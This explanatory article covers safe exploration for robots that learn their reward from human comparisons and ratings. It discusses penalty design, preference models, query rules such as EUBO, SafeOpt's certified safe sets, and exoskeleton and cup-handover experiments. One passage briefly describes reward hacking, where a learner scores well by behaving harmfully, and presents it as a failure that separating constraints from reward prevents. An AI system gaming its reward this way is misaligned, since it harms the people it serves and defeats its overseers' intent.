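# Keeping a robot's exploration safe while its reward is still being learned from people

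## What is at risk when a robot explores before its reward is known?

Safe exploration is the problem of learning by trial and error without doing serious harm. A robot learns by trying actions whose outcomes it cannot yet predict, and some of them go badly. A bad attempt in a simulator wastes a little computing time, but on real hardware it can strip a gearbox or bruise a person. Control engineers and machine-learning researchers have built several families of methods for safe exploration, most of which assume that somebody has already written a formula for what the robot should achieve.

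For robots that work close to people, that assumption often fails. Nobody has a formula for a comfortable ride or a pleasant way to be handed a cup. The goal exists only in people's judgement, so the robot has to infer it from their comparisons, their ratings and the moments when they take over the controls. At first the robot doesn't know what people want, and often it doesn't know what will hurt them either. Whether an existing safety guarantee still holds depends largely on whether it involves the goal.

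### The handover example

Suppose a robot arm hands a cup to a seated person, and the only setting that can vary is the handover speed, from 0.1 to 1 metre per second. Nobody knows how much the person will like each speed, and after a handover the person can only say whether it was better than the one before. A sensor in the robot's wrist measures the contact force when the cup meets the hand, and that force must stay under a limit, say 20 newtons.

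Each handover is a *trial*. The *reward* is a number for how much the person likes the handover, and the robot tries to maximize it. The force limit is a *safety constraint*, which every trial must meet no matter how much the person likes it. A *policy* is the rule that determines what the robot does in each situation. "Move at 0.3 metres per second" is a crude but complete policy, and a subtler one would slow the arm as the person's hand comes near. *Exploration* means running trials with uncertain outcomes to learn from them.

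A real experiment came close to this example. In *Learning Dynamic Robot-to-Human Object Handover from Human Feedback*, Kupcsik, Hsu and Lee (2016) had an industrial arm with a force sensor in its wrist hand over a 1.5-litre water bottle. They judged a good reward too hard to write by hand, so people rated handovers from 1 to 10 or compared one with another, and the robot adjusted seven settings, including the stiffness of the arm and the firmness of the grip. It needed 40 handovers before the first change to its policy and 10 more before each later one. The estimated rating rose from 6.8 to about 8. When the receiver stood still, good handovers took between 0.4 and 0.6 seconds, and in the disliked ones the robot typically held on to the bottle for a second or two. The test covered only one object and a small number of people, but it still involved dozens of physical contacts with a person,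 many of them before the robot had any useful idea of what that person liked.

One of two mathematical tools that recur in this field is the *Gaussian process*, a statistical model of an unknown function, such as the relation between handover speed and contact force. From a few measurements, it computes an estimate μ(θ) of the force and an error bar σ(θ) for every speed θ. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model assumes similar settings give similar results. A formula called the kernel sets how fast that similarity fades as the settings get further apart. After trials at 0.2 and 0.3 metres per second, the model might estimate the force at 11 newtons, give or take 1, for a speed of 0.35 metres per second, and at 19 newtons, give or take 8, for 0.8 metres per second. Kupcsik and colleagues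 used the same kind of model to represent how much the person liked the handover.

Tuning a single speed treats the whole handover as one throw of the dice. A *Markov decision process* breaks it into steps. In the definition that Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, use, it consists of

- a set of states (where the arm, the cup and the hand are);
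- a set of actions (the motor commands);
- the probability of each next state, given the present state and action;
- a reward r for each state and action;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

Reinforcement learning uses experience to look for the policy with the largest expected total of discounted reward, γᵗ·r, over all steps t. With large neural networks, this typically takes millions of interactions. Tuning with Gaussian processes takes far fewer trials, and Stenger and colleagues say it typically involves fewer than ten settings and perhaps tens of experiments.

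### Why not make harm part of the reward?

The obvious way to keep the person safe is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the force passes 20 newtons, and then let the robot maximize what remains. Engineers often use penalties like this. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that a finite penalty is enough if failure follows within a bounded time once it has become unavoidable. When the penalty is large enough, the best policy for the penalized reward never fails if failure is avoidable, and it collects as much reward as the best safe policy. The paper also cites a benchmark in which plain penalties beat a well-known algorithm built for constraints.

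The trouble starts with the size of the penalty. For a process that runs in discrete steps, their sufficient value is

p* = [ R·(1 − γᵀ⁺¹)/(1 − γ) + (R_out − R_in)/γ − V_min ] / γᵀ

Here T is the longest time to failure once failure has become unavoidable, and R is the highest reward available in those states. R_out is the highest reward for a step that leaves the safe states, R_in is the lowest reward for a step that stays within them, and V_min is the lowest total reward that the best safe policy collects from any safe starting point. Nearly every term depends on the reward. Suppose the reward per step lies between 0 and 1, R_in and V_min are 0, γ is 0.9 and T is 10 steps. The formula then gives a penalty of about 23. If the person's rewards turn out to range from 0 to 10 instead, the penalty is 229. If failure takes 50 steps instead of 10, the penalty is over 2,000 even with rewards between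 0 and 1. A robot still learning the reward from comparisons such as "this one was better" does not know these values, and its estimates of them change with every answer.

Larger penalties for failure do not harm the final optimum in theory, but Massiani and colleagues warn that an arbitrarily large penalty can spoil exploration and make the numerical problem badly behaved. Gaussian processes also assume smooth functions, and Stenger and colleagues note that it may take considerable expertise to set a penalty for failed trials that does not create an abrupt jump in the data.

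The theorem also covers only the rule "never fail". For a limit that allows some of the bad quantity, there may be no penalty that gives the correct answer. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, a paper against fixed penalties in deep learning, give the example of making cos x as small as possible for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x below some limit ε. The correct answer is the x at which sin x equals ε, but no penalty of the form c·sin x added to the objective produces it. For every c below 1 the minimum is at π/2, which ignores the limit, and for every c above 1 it is at 0, which gives up far more than the limit requires. Massiani and colleagues found something similar for small allowances of risk. In their example, the best permitted policy takes a dangerous action one time in ten. Under a penalty of exactly 10, every frequency of danger from never to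 always scores the same, and under any other penalty the best policy takes the action either always or never.

In software, researchers can search for a tolerable coefficient by trial and error. Ramirez and colleagues show a case that took seven full training runs. With a person in the chair, each of those runs would expose them to another set of physical contacts with the robot.

The more serious objection concerns what happens before learning ends. A robot that learns about danger only through a penalty has to incur the penalty first, so even a perfectly scaled penalty would not prevent the cup from striking someone's hand the first time. Gu, Kshirsagar and colleagues (2023) write in *A Human-Centered Safe Robot Reinforcement Learning Framework with Interactive Behaviors* that without a model of its surroundings, a robot cannot avoid a destructive action unless it has already tried that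 action or a similar one. The survey *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes methods that include safety in the objective as leaving the agent free to explore every action and state, whether safe or not.

For these reasons, most work on safe exploration keeps the safety constraint separate from the reward and maximizes the reward subject to that constraint. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, add that this separation stops a learner from scoring well by behaving harmfully, a failure known as reward hacking. The separation matters more when the reward is a guess. If the robot misreads a few answers and wrongly concludes that the person loves fast handovers, the learned reward will push it towards high speeds, but a separate force limit will still hold it back.

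Handover researchers already roughly separate what the robot learns from what keeps the user safe. *Learning-based Dynamic Robot-to-Human Handover* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used preference learning to make handovers more effective and relied on impedance control for the user's safety. Impedance control makes an arm yield to a push somewhat as a spring does. But learning and safety can easily overlap. Kupcsik and colleagues let people's ratings tune the arm's stiffness, which helps determine how hard the arm pushes.

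Penalties are still appropriate in some cases. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends them for exploration in simulation, for constraints that express preferences rather than physical limits, and for violations from which the system can recover. Recoverable violations include a slightly abrupt handover but not a broken finger.

### Four states of knowledge about the constraint

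Separating the constraint from the reward helps only to the extent that somebody knows the constraint. Four different situations can arise with the seated person and the arm, and one robot can be in all four at once.

When the safety constraint and the robot's dynamics are both known, the robot can be kept within the constraint while the reward is still uncertain. If the gripper must never come within 10 centimetres of the person's face, and the engineers have an accurate model of how the arm moves and a reliable reading of where the face is, software can check each movement before the arm makes it. One way to do this is with a control barrier function, a function of the robot's state that a controller keeps from falling below zero. The guarantee doesn't depend on knowing what speeds the person prefers, because the check doesn't use that information.

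**Measured constraint.** Everyone agrees on the 20-newton limit, but nobody can calculate which speeds will produce that force, because it depends on the hand, the grip and the angle. The sensor measures the force only after contact, so the robot must use the trials it has already run to predict the force in new ones. This makes the guarantee statistical, and only as good as the force model. The guarantee still doesn't need to refer to the reward, as long as the robot keeps its force and reward models separate.

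Some constraints can be learned only from people. Some handovers feel threatening at forces well below any limit, and no sensor measures whether a person feels the robot is too close. *Maximising Coefficiency of Human-Robot Handovers through Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested a mug-passing robot on twelve people. It cites evidence that the distance a person finds comfortable changes with how menacing and how smooth the robot's motion seems, and notes that preferences often shift as people get used to the task. People can also report danger wrongly, a problem that Gu and colleagues say existing methods often neglect.

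Such a constraint can be inferred from examples of safe behaviour if the demonstrator's cost function is known. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) reasons that if the demonstrator passed up a path that their cost function ranks as better, that path must have broken a rule. When the reward is also unknown, this inference fails, because a detour around the person's left side might reflect either a constraint or a preference. The safety guarantee then depends directly on people's judgement and needs new assumptions about how reliable that judgement is.

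A robot may spill hot tea because nobody thought to tell it not to tilt the cup. *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning* (2017) demonstrates this kind of risk in a small grid world. Every demonstration reached the goal without entering an unsafe cell, so the data did not indicate that those cells were unsafe. The policy learned from the demonstrations entered an unsafe cell within 64 steps with probability 82.6%, compared with 24.6% for the expert's policy. No method can certify a safety condition that appears nowhere in its rules, measurements or feedback. The only remaining protection is general caution, such as a low top speed and a small workspace.

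Which safety guarantees still hold when the reward is unknown therefore depends on how the danger is identified. If the safety constraint is known, the guarantees can hold in full. If the constraint has to be measured, they are only as reliable as the measurements and the model. They are weaker when danger is a matter of human opinion, and there is no guarantee against a danger that nobody has expressed.

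### What a method can promise

The word "safe" covers several different promises, and a paper may prove one while its reader hears another. Suppose that learning takes 50 handovers.

| Promise | What it means for the arm |
|---|---|
| Categorical safety | The force never exceeds 20 newtons, provided the stated assumptions hold |
| High-probability safety over the whole run | With probability of at least 99%, not one of the 50 handovers exceeds 20 newtons |
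| Expected cost within a budget | On average, no more than one handover in a hundred exceeds 20 newtons |
| Near-optimal final behaviour | The person likes the final speed almost as much as the best safe speed |
| A bound on the number of trials | The robot settles on a speed within 50 handovers |

The survey *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) divides safety into three levels: constraints are guaranteed to hold, hold with a stated probability, or are only encouraged. A fixed penalty, as engineers usually use it, provides only the third level.

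A 99% safety guarantee over the whole run is stronger than a 99% guarantee for each handover. If each handover is safe with probability 99%, independently of the others, the chance of at least one violation in 50 handovers is about 39%. The whole-run guarantee limits that chance to 1%.

A budget on expected cost is weaker still, because it limits only the average. It is the usual criterion in constrained Markov decision processes, which add a cost and a budget to the model described above. Oh and colleagues object that it "can still permit rare but catastrophic failures" in single runs, and they ask instead that the probability of failure be exactly zero. That is the right standard for preventing a broken finger, but according to the review of Lyapunov and barrier methods, hard constraints need accurate models and make behavior more conservative. Here, that would mean an arm slower than the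 person would like.

Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove that with high probability their method keeps the expected cost within budget in every episode (one complete run of the task), stops after a finite number of episodes and ends close to the best policy it could safely reach. Because the budget limits the average cost, an individual run could still exceed it. In their hardware test with a remote-controlled race car, the cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions with an obstacle made of tyres, so a light bump could in principle stay within budget.

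An unknown reward affects the guarantee of near-optimality most, because "almost as good as the best safe speed" has no definite meaning until the person's answers establish what counts as good. It also affects the bound on the number of trials. The bound that Vignola and colleagues derive counts the episodes needed to learn how the robot moves when the reward function is given. Learning the reward from a person adds to that number, by an amount that depends on how informative and consistent the answers are.

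### Why the first trial needs prior knowledge

If the arm starts with no data, model or advice, any speed it picks might break the limit, and it has no basis for choosing one over another. Vignola and colleagues call safety "ill-posed" in this situation, since no policy can be certified safe without some assumption about how the world behaves.

Ray, Nakahira and Kar (2024) prove a version of this in *Sample-Optimal Zero-Violation Safety For Continuous Control*. Their robot's state x changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)·u, where u is the command, g describes how commands affect the state, and f is the drift, the motion that happens whatever the command. If the controller knows g and the boundary of the safe set but not f, and sees only the present instant, no policy can ensure zero violations. Intuitively, at the boundary an unknown drift may push the state outwards harder than the chosen command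 pushes it back, and the controller cannot detect this from a single instant.

Surprisingly little extra information changes the result. It is enough to know an arbitrarily short stretch of recent motion, the directions in which commands act (for example, that steering left turns a vehicle left), and rough bounds on how strongly they act. The correction may still demand more force than real motors can deliver, so the method starts correcting at a safety margin inside the boundary.

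Methods that don't rely on strong prior knowledge do not guarantee safety throughout learning. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (2021) assumes only a signal that reports damage, and proves that the learner will identify every unsafe action in finite expected time. This limits how long the learner is exposed to harm, but harm can still occur during that time. *A Learnable Safety Measure* (Heim, von Rohr and colleagues, 2019) presents a method that learns from experience which combinations of state and action are safe. The method led to far fewer failures during learning, but it can guarantee safety only once learning is done.

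Methods meant to guarantee safety from the first trial rely on prior knowledge, which takes one of a few forms. The simplest is a *seed set*, a few settings known to be safe before learning starts. For example, an engineer might use a dummy hand to establish that moving at 0.1 metres per second never exerts more than 5 newtons. Safe Bayesian optimization starts from such a set and works outwards, running a trial only if a model predicts that it will be safe even after allowing for the error bars.

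A second form is a safe baseline policy, perhaps slow and dull, obtained from old data or a simulator. The method of Wendl and colleagues lets the robot try something new as long as the cost so far plus a pessimistic estimate of future cost stays under the budget. Otherwise, it hands control back to the baseline. The third form is a model of the robot with a bound on its error. Vignola and colleagues require at least one policy that stays within budget, with some margin, under every version of the dynamics that the bound allows. For the race car, they calibrated the model on recordings of real driving.

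Kupcsik and colleagues also relied on prior knowledge, but without a theorem. They set the initial grip so that the fingers would not begin to open until the person was carrying half the bottle's weight, which kept the robot from dropping the bottle even before it had learned anything.

None of these starting points depends on the reward, so a robot can have them before it knows what anyone wants, but they limit what it can find out later. Vignola and colleagues guarantee near-optimality only among policies that the robot can reach from its safe start through a continuous chain of safe ones. If the person's favourite way of receiving a cup lies beyond an unsafe gap, the robot may never discover it. The problem is harder when only people can say what is dangerous. An engineer can check a speed of 0.1 metres per second against a force sensor, but the seated person may not know whether it feels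 safe until the cup is moving.

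## What can people's feedback tell a robot about its reward, and what does it leave open?

People can usually tell which of two robot handovers was better, even when they can't give either one a numerical score. *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization* (Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues, 2019) cites findings from information retrieval and autonomous driving that such comparisons are more reliable than numerical scores. However, a choice between two trials provides at most one bit of information, and it doesn't show whether either trial was acceptable.

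### From answers to a utility

The usual model treats the reward of each setting x as a *latent utility* u(x), which nobody observes directly. When the person compares handovers A and B, the model assumes that the one with the higher utility usually wins, and wins more reliably the larger the gap. In the *logit* version,

P(person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−[u(A) − u(B)]/c))

where c measures how noisy the answers are. Suppose that the person's utility is 2 for a handover at 0.3 metres per second and 1 for a handover at 0.6, and that c is 1. The person then prefers the slower handover 73% of the time. A gap of 2 would raise that to 88%, and with no gap the answer is a coin toss.

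The *probit* version begins with the source of the noise. Tucker and colleagues assume that the person's impression of each trial is its utility plus a random Gaussian error with standard deviation σ, and that the person picks whichever impression is higher. This gives

P(person prefers A to B) = Φ([u(A) − u(B)] / (√2·σ))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The two formulas differ most over blunders. If σ is set so that both give 73% at a gap of 1, then at a gap of 6 the logit model expects a wrong answer about once in 400 comparisons and the probit model about once in 9,000. A single slip therefore distorts a probit estimate more. Tucker, Li and colleagues (2022), in *POLAR*, a software toolbox for tuning robots from people's feedback, report that the logit form worked better in practice, and credit its heavier tail.

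An answer concerns only two settings, and a Gaussian process carries it over to the rest. Before any answers, the process gives every utility a mean of 0 and the same error bar. Bayes' rule then multiplies this prior by the probability of each answer received:

P(u | answers) ∝ P(u) · P(answer 1 | u) · P(answer 2 | u) · …

The result is not Gaussian, so most methods use the *Laplace approximation*. They find the most probable utility curve and center a Gaussian on it, with a width set by how sharply the probability falls away from that peak.

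Suppose a person compares handover speeds of 0.2 and 0.8 metres per second, which are far enough apart that their utilities are uncorrelated under the kernel. Each utility has a prior mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the slower speed's advantage over the faster one has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.41. The person tries both and prefers the slower one. Under the logit model with c = 1, the estimated advantage rises to 0.67, with a standard deviation of 1.18. One answer has therefore moved the estimate by about half its original standard deviation and reduced the uncertainty by about a sixth.

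### What comparisons cannot fix

Adding 10 to every utility in these formulas changes nothing, because the formulas use only the differences between utilities. In the two-speed example, the model's estimate of the average utility stays at 0, give or take 0.71, however many times the person compares the two speeds. The model assigns some speeds utilities above zero and others utilities below it, but the zero point comes from the prior, not from the person's comparisons.

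The feedback doesn't determine the scale of the utilities either. Doubling every utility and the noise level c leaves every choice probability unchanged, so a utility gap of 1 has meaning only relative to the noise. Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga (2021), in *Preferential Bayesian optimisation with Skew Gaussian Processes*, fix the noise variance at one half "for identifiability reasons". This does no harm when the goal is to find the best setting, which is the same on any scale.

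A robot cannot learn from comparisons alone which speeds meet a safety rule such as "every speed with utility above zero is safe", because comparisons don't show where zero lies. Suppose two people give identical answers to every question, but the robot's handovers range from pleasant to dull for one and from alarming to terrifying for the other. The robot would learn the same utility curve from both.

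A robot that infers which actions are unsafe from a ranking can mislabel them, as a format described in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) shows. The robot in that paper learns a penalty for side effects such as breaking a vase. In a ranking query, the person picks the safer of two actions, and the robot marks that one acceptable and the other unacceptable. If both are unsafe, the person picks at random, so the robot can mark an action that breaks the vase as acceptable. If both are safe, the robot marks a harmless action as unacceptable. The approval format avoids these errors because the person judges each action separately and can reject both.

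Absolute answers of that kind supply the missing zero point of the utility scale. Benavoli and colleagues add a "valid" or "non-valid" label to each trial and set the chance of a "valid" label at Φ(u(x)), where u(x) is the utility of setting x and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. A setting with utility 1 is then labelled "valid" 84% of the time, and one with utility −1 only 16%. Adding 10 to every utility would make "valid" almost certain everywhere, which would not fit the labels. On a benchmark with a hidden invalid region, this model reached the optimum faster than the common method of adding a large penalty. Safety studies have used crash reports, takeovers and "unsafe" labels on a walking quadruped in a similar way.

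Labels have their own drawback, because the learner had to try invalid settings to find out that they were invalid. This does little harm in the manufacturing problems that Benavoli and colleagues had in mind, where a bad setting just yields no product. The model also uses one curve for both preference and validity, so it treats a setting that people like more as more likely to be valid. But a person may well enjoy a brisk handover that comes close to the force limit, and a single curve cannot represent something both well liked and dangerous. This is another reason to keep the force model separate from the reward model.

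### Choosing the next pair, and why a good question can be a bad trial

Because answers are scarce, the robot should choose its questions well. Each question requires physical trials. In *Efficient Controller Learning from Human Preferences and Numerical Data*, a 2026 paper on controller tuning, for example, each evaluation requires running the controller on the real system.

*Thompson sampling* is the simplest rule in common use. The computer draws one complete utility curve at random from the posterior, has the robot run the setting where that curve peaks, and asks the person to compare it with another trial. Some curves peak by chance where the error bars are wide, so the robot tries those settings too. As the error bars shrink, the curves become more alike and the robot mostly tries settings near the favourite.

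A more deliberate rule scores every possible pair. *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes* (2022) defines the expected utility of the best option, or EUBO:

EUBO(x₁, x₂) = E[ max{u(x₁), u(x₂)} ]

and the robot runs the pair with the highest score. The formula looks as if it only rewarded good settings, but it is also a rule for learning. Astudillo, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *qEUBO*, extend an earlier proof that if the person never errs, the pair with the highest EUBO is also the best possible last question: it leads, on average, to the best final recommendation. With logit noise of size c, the loss compared with that error-free ideal is at most about 0.28·c for a question with two options. Wu and Gardner (2026), in *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning*, have since derived an exact formula for this one-step look-ahead under preference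 feedback, a calculation previously considered intractable, and it often beat existing rules on benchmarks.

To see how EUBO affects the seated person, suppose the robot already knows that 0.3 metres per second has utility 1 and can pair it with one of two other speeds.

| Speed to compare with 0.3 m/s | Estimated utility | EUBO of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 m/s | 0.9, give or take 0.2 | 1.04 |
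| 0.9 m/s | 0, give or take 2 | 1.40 |

The rule selects 0.9 metres per second. The robot predicts that the person will like that speed less, but the prediction is so uncertain that the possible gain outweighs the probable disappointment. Asking the person about this speed would be sensible, but trying it sends the cup towards someone's hand at nearly the arm's top speed, and the rule doesn't account for contact force. Untried settings are often extreme, so a rule that favours uncertain settings will also tend to favour dangerous ones, unless a separate constraint removes those first.

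EUBO does make exploration gentler in one way, because once the robot has found a good setting, the rule keeps using it as one half of the pair. Expected improvement, a rule borrowed from ordinary Bayesian optimization, tends to avoid running the favourite again, and Astudillo and colleagues show that this can stop it from ever reaching the best setting. So with EUBO, many of the trials repeat something the person already likes, but the other half of each pair is unrestricted.

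### How many answers does it take?

One might expect comparisons to need far more trials than scores do, because each contains so much less. Kayal, Vakili and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback*, prove that the number grows at about the same rate. Their measure is *regret*, the total shortfall of all the pairs that the learner runs. If x* is the person's true favourite, the regret after T comparisons is

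R(T) = Σ ½·[ P(x* beats x_t) + P(x* beats x′_t) − 1 ]

where x_t and x′_t are the two settings in comparison t. They show that, with high probability, R(T) grows no faster than √(Γ(T)·T), up to logarithmic factors. Γ(T) measures how much T observations could reveal about the unknown function, and for very smooth functions it grows extremely slowly, so the average regret per comparison shrinks towards zero.

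Earlier bounds were much looser. One contained the square of a constant κ, which becomes large when some settings are far better than others. People nearly always give the same answer when they compare such settings, so we learn little about the size of the gap. With utilities between −5 and 5, κ exceeds 22,000 and its square is almost half a billion. The new algorithm removes κ from the leading term by working in rounds. In each round it compares the pairs whose outcome is most uncertain, then discards every setting that is unlikely to be the favourite. Later rounds therefore compare only settings of similar utility.

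The theorem also defines "near-optimal" without units. After enough comparisons, the chance that the person would prefer the true favourite to the robot's choice is at most ½ + ε. With ε = 0.05, the person would pick the favourite at most 55% of the time, which is close to indifference. For very smooth functions, the number of comparisons needed grows roughly as 1/ε².

"The same number" holds only up to constant and logarithmic factors, and the bound applies only when T is large enough. Kayal and colleagues call their comparison with the known lower limit for scores informal because the two settings assume different noise. Each comparison a person makes may also take two trials, where a score takes one. The result also assumes a known kernel and a limit on the utility function's complexity (a bound on its RKHS norm).

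The problem that Kayal and colleagues solve has no safety constraint. The first round covers the whole range of settings and lasts about √T comparisons, where T is the total number. If T is 100, the first round has 10 comparisons, or 20 handovers, chosen only for their uncertainty. If the kernel fades with distance, as the usual ones do, the most uncertain pair before any data is the pair furthest apart, so the seated person's first comparison would be between 0.1 and 1 metre per second. Later rounds drop settings that the person dislikes, whether or not they are dangerous. In the numerical experiments, regret was high in the early rounds and then fell sharply. One test used restaurants from Yelp reviews as the options, where a poor early suggestion does no physical harm.

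### Rating a robot while wearing it

The best-known hardware experiments used Atalante, an exoskeleton made by the company Wandercraft. It has 12 motorized joints and walks for people who cannot. Engineers knew how to generate stable gaits for it but had no formula for a comfortable one. They could not use metabolic effort, a common yardstick for assistive devices, because the wearer does not need to make any.

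In the 2019 study, three able-bodied people each tried 20 gaits with step lengths between 8 and 18 centimetres. After each trial, the wearer compared that gait with the previous one, because people had difficulty remembering more than two. Wearers could also ask for longer or shorter steps. Thompson sampling chose the next gait. Afterwards, each wearer walked with the gaits that the model rated highest, middling and lowest, without being told which was which. All three people ranked the gaits in the predicted order.

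Tucker, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits*, increased the number of settings from one to six and tested six able-bodied people for 30 trials each. To limit computation, the algorithm considered at each step only the gaits already tried and those on a random line through its current best guess. At the end, each wearer compared the predicted favourite with four random gaits. The favourite won all four comparisons for four people, three for the fifth and only one for the sixth. Wearers also differed in what they valued in a gait, and a measure of static stability predicted one person's choices better than the others'. *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences* (2025) is a more recent example of work on wearable robots.

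These trials kept the safety constraints separate from the learned reward, so none of the wearers depended on the preference model for their safety. The gaits came from a library that engineers had computed in advance to be stable, and the wearers decided when to stop each trial. The learner could select an unpleasant gait, but only from that library.

In *ROIAL*, Li, Tucker and colleagues (2020) wanted to map an exoskeleton wearer's likes and dislikes across 1,750 gaits, which meant trying more of the bad ones. After each trial, they asked the wearer for one of four labels and, optionally, a comparison between gaits. The lowest label, "very bad", meant that the wearer felt unsafe or so uncomfortable that they never wanted to repeat the gait. Each label provides up to two bits of information. The labels also give the model a threshold, and the gaits below it make up what Li and colleagues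 call the region of avoidance.

Their algorithm treats that threshold optimistically. It allows a gait if

estimated utility + λ × error bar > threshold

with λ = 0.45 in the human trials. A gait whose estimate is 0.1 below the threshold, with an error bar of 0.5, passes the test because 0.45 × 0.5 is more than 0.1. A safe-exploration method would subtract the error bar and refuse it. Li and colleagues chose optimism deliberately, on the grounds that an occasional bad gait was tolerable and that strict safe exploration would be too conservative. That is a reasonable choice when a bad gait means discomfort on a machine that is walking stably, and a poor one when it means a fall.

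For three wearers with 30 training trials each, most predicted labels were within one category of the wearer's own. An error of one category matters most at the bottom of the scale, because the label just above "very bad" meant the wearer disliked the gait but did not feel unsafe.

### When the answers are noisy or the person changes

The error bars on the utility are only as accurate as the assumptions about the person's answers. In the earlier example, if the person compares speeds of 0.2 and 0.8 metres per second 20 times and prefers each one 10 times, the model with c = 1 estimates a utility gap of 0 ± 0.43. Setting c to 0.5, which assumes more reliable answers, would shrink the error bar to 0.22, even though the person gave the same 20 answers. In simulations, Li and colleagues found that noisier feedback slowed learning. When the noise is random and the person answers honestly, the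 main remedy is to ask more questions.

Some inconsistency in people's feedback doesn't average out. Li and colleagues suspect that the order in which people tried the gaits biased their labels, and they expect labels to be noisier than comparisons because labeling consistently requires remembering all the earlier gaits. Tucker and colleagues note in the *POLAR* paper that a wearer may suggest a faster gait and then find it uncomfortable. They recommend treating suggestions as noisier than comparisons, and labels as noisier still. This ordering is awkward for safety because the labels fix the reward's zero point.

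Even when people's answers contain no errors, approximating the posterior can mislead a robot about its reward. Benavoli and colleagues proved that the true posterior under the probit model is skewed, sometimes strongly, while the Laplace approximation is always symmetric. In a one-dimensional example with seven error-free comparisons, the approximation badly underestimated both the average utility and its plausible range at one of the points they examined. When they used each posterior to choose trials, the exact one led to a point close to the best setting by the second step, while the approximation led to the edge of the search space, which on a robot is where the fastest and stiffest settings are.

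Drift in a person's preferences is harder to notice because all of these likelihoods treat every answer as evidence about one fixed utility. Suppose the person preferred the slow handover in the first 10 of the 20 comparisons, got used to the arm, and preferred the fast one in the last 10. The model gives the same result as before, a gap of 0, give or take 0.43. This result suggests with some confidence that the person is indifferent, though they never were, and more answers would only narrow the error bar around that wrong value.

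Tucker and colleagues list changing preferences as future work in the six-setting exoskeleton study. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, develops comparison queries for changing rewards and a model of how those rewards change. The 2019 exoskeleton method allows a cruder fix. It lets each answer have its own noise level, so an engineer could assign more noise to old answers to give them less weight. The error bars would then widen again over time, as they should, but somebody has to decide how quickly, and the already scarce comparisons would provide even less information. A person's threshold for "unsafe" can change too. Someone who has received 40 cups without incident may stop calling a fast handover frightening, although the force on their hand is the same as on the first day.

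## Does safe Bayesian optimization stay safe when the objective comes from preferences?

Safe Bayesian optimization runs only the trials that its model predicts will be safe, even allowing for the model's uncertainty. It can stay safe when the objective comes from people's comparisons, as long as safety is measured separately, for example with a force sensor. Using comparisons mainly affects how fast the robot learns and whether anyone can prove that it ends up near the best setting.

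### How SafeOpt widens the range of permitted trials

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, the algorithm that much of this work builds on. To see how it works with the force limit on the handover, let the *force margin* g(x) at speed x be 20 newtons minus the contact force, so that a speed is safe if its margin is at least 0.

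SafeOpt starts from a seed set, which here is the single speed of 0.1 metres per second, where the engineer's dummy hand showed a margin of at least 15 newtons. A Gaussian process then models the margin and gives every speed an interval, μ(x) ± β·σ(x), with a lower bound ℓ(x) and an upper bound u(x). A larger β widens the interval, which makes SafeOpt more cautious. SafeOpt keeps only the overlap of all the intervals so far, so the bounds can only tighten.

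To certify a speed the arm has never tried, SafeOpt also needs a limit L on how steeply the margin can change. Suppose that after some trials at 0.3 metres per second, the lower bound on the margin there is 8 newtons, and that L is 40 newtons per metre per second. Changing the speed by 0.2 metres per second can then reduce the margin by at most 40 × 0.2 = 8 newtons, so every speed from 0.1 to 0.5 metres per second has a margin of at least 0. In general, SafeOpt uses the lower bound ℓ(x) at a setting x to certify every setting within a distance ℓ(x)/L of x. All the settings certified this way make up the *certified safe set*, and SafeOpt never runs a trial outside it.

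Further trials push the edge outwards, in steps that shrink as the margin does:

| Speed of the trial (m/s) | Lower bound on the margin (N) | Certified radius | Fastest certified speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15 | 0.375 | 0.475 |
| 0.3 | 8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.075 | 0.575 |
| 0.575 | 1 | 0.025 | 0.6 |

Some certified settings are worth another trial because the result might enlarge the safe set. SafeOpt calls these *expanders* and finds them with the upper bound. If the upper bound at 0.3 is 12 newtons, a favourable result there could certify speeds up to 0.6. The edge in the second row is 0.5, so 0.3 is an expander at that stage. If the upper bound at 0.1 is 16 newtons, even the best result there would certify speeds only up to 0.5, so 0.1 is not an expander.

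Other certified settings are worth trying because they might be the best. These *maximizers* are the settings whose upper bound on the objective is at least as high as the highest lower bound in the safe set. At each step, SafeOpt tries the expander or maximizer with the widest interval. With high probability, it never runs an unsafe trial and eventually finds a setting almost as good as the best one reachable by such a chain of certified steps.

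### A threshold on the objective itself

The original SafeOpt maximized an unknown function f and required f(x) ≥ h at every trial. It had no separate safety function, so a trial was unsafe exactly when its reward was too low. This suited the applications Sui and colleagues had in mind in 2015, which included recommending films without ever suggesting one the viewer would strongly dislike and choosing spinal stimulation patterns without ever causing pain. Stenger and colleagues credit a 2016 study with bringing safe Bayesian optimization to robotics, and that study also placed its safety limit on performance.

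This version does not work when the robot knows the utility only through comparisons. To certify a handover as safe, it needs a lower bound on the utility itself. Comparisons do not determine the utility's zero point, so the lower bounds would stay loose however many comparisons the robot collected, and nobody could choose a meaningful threshold h.

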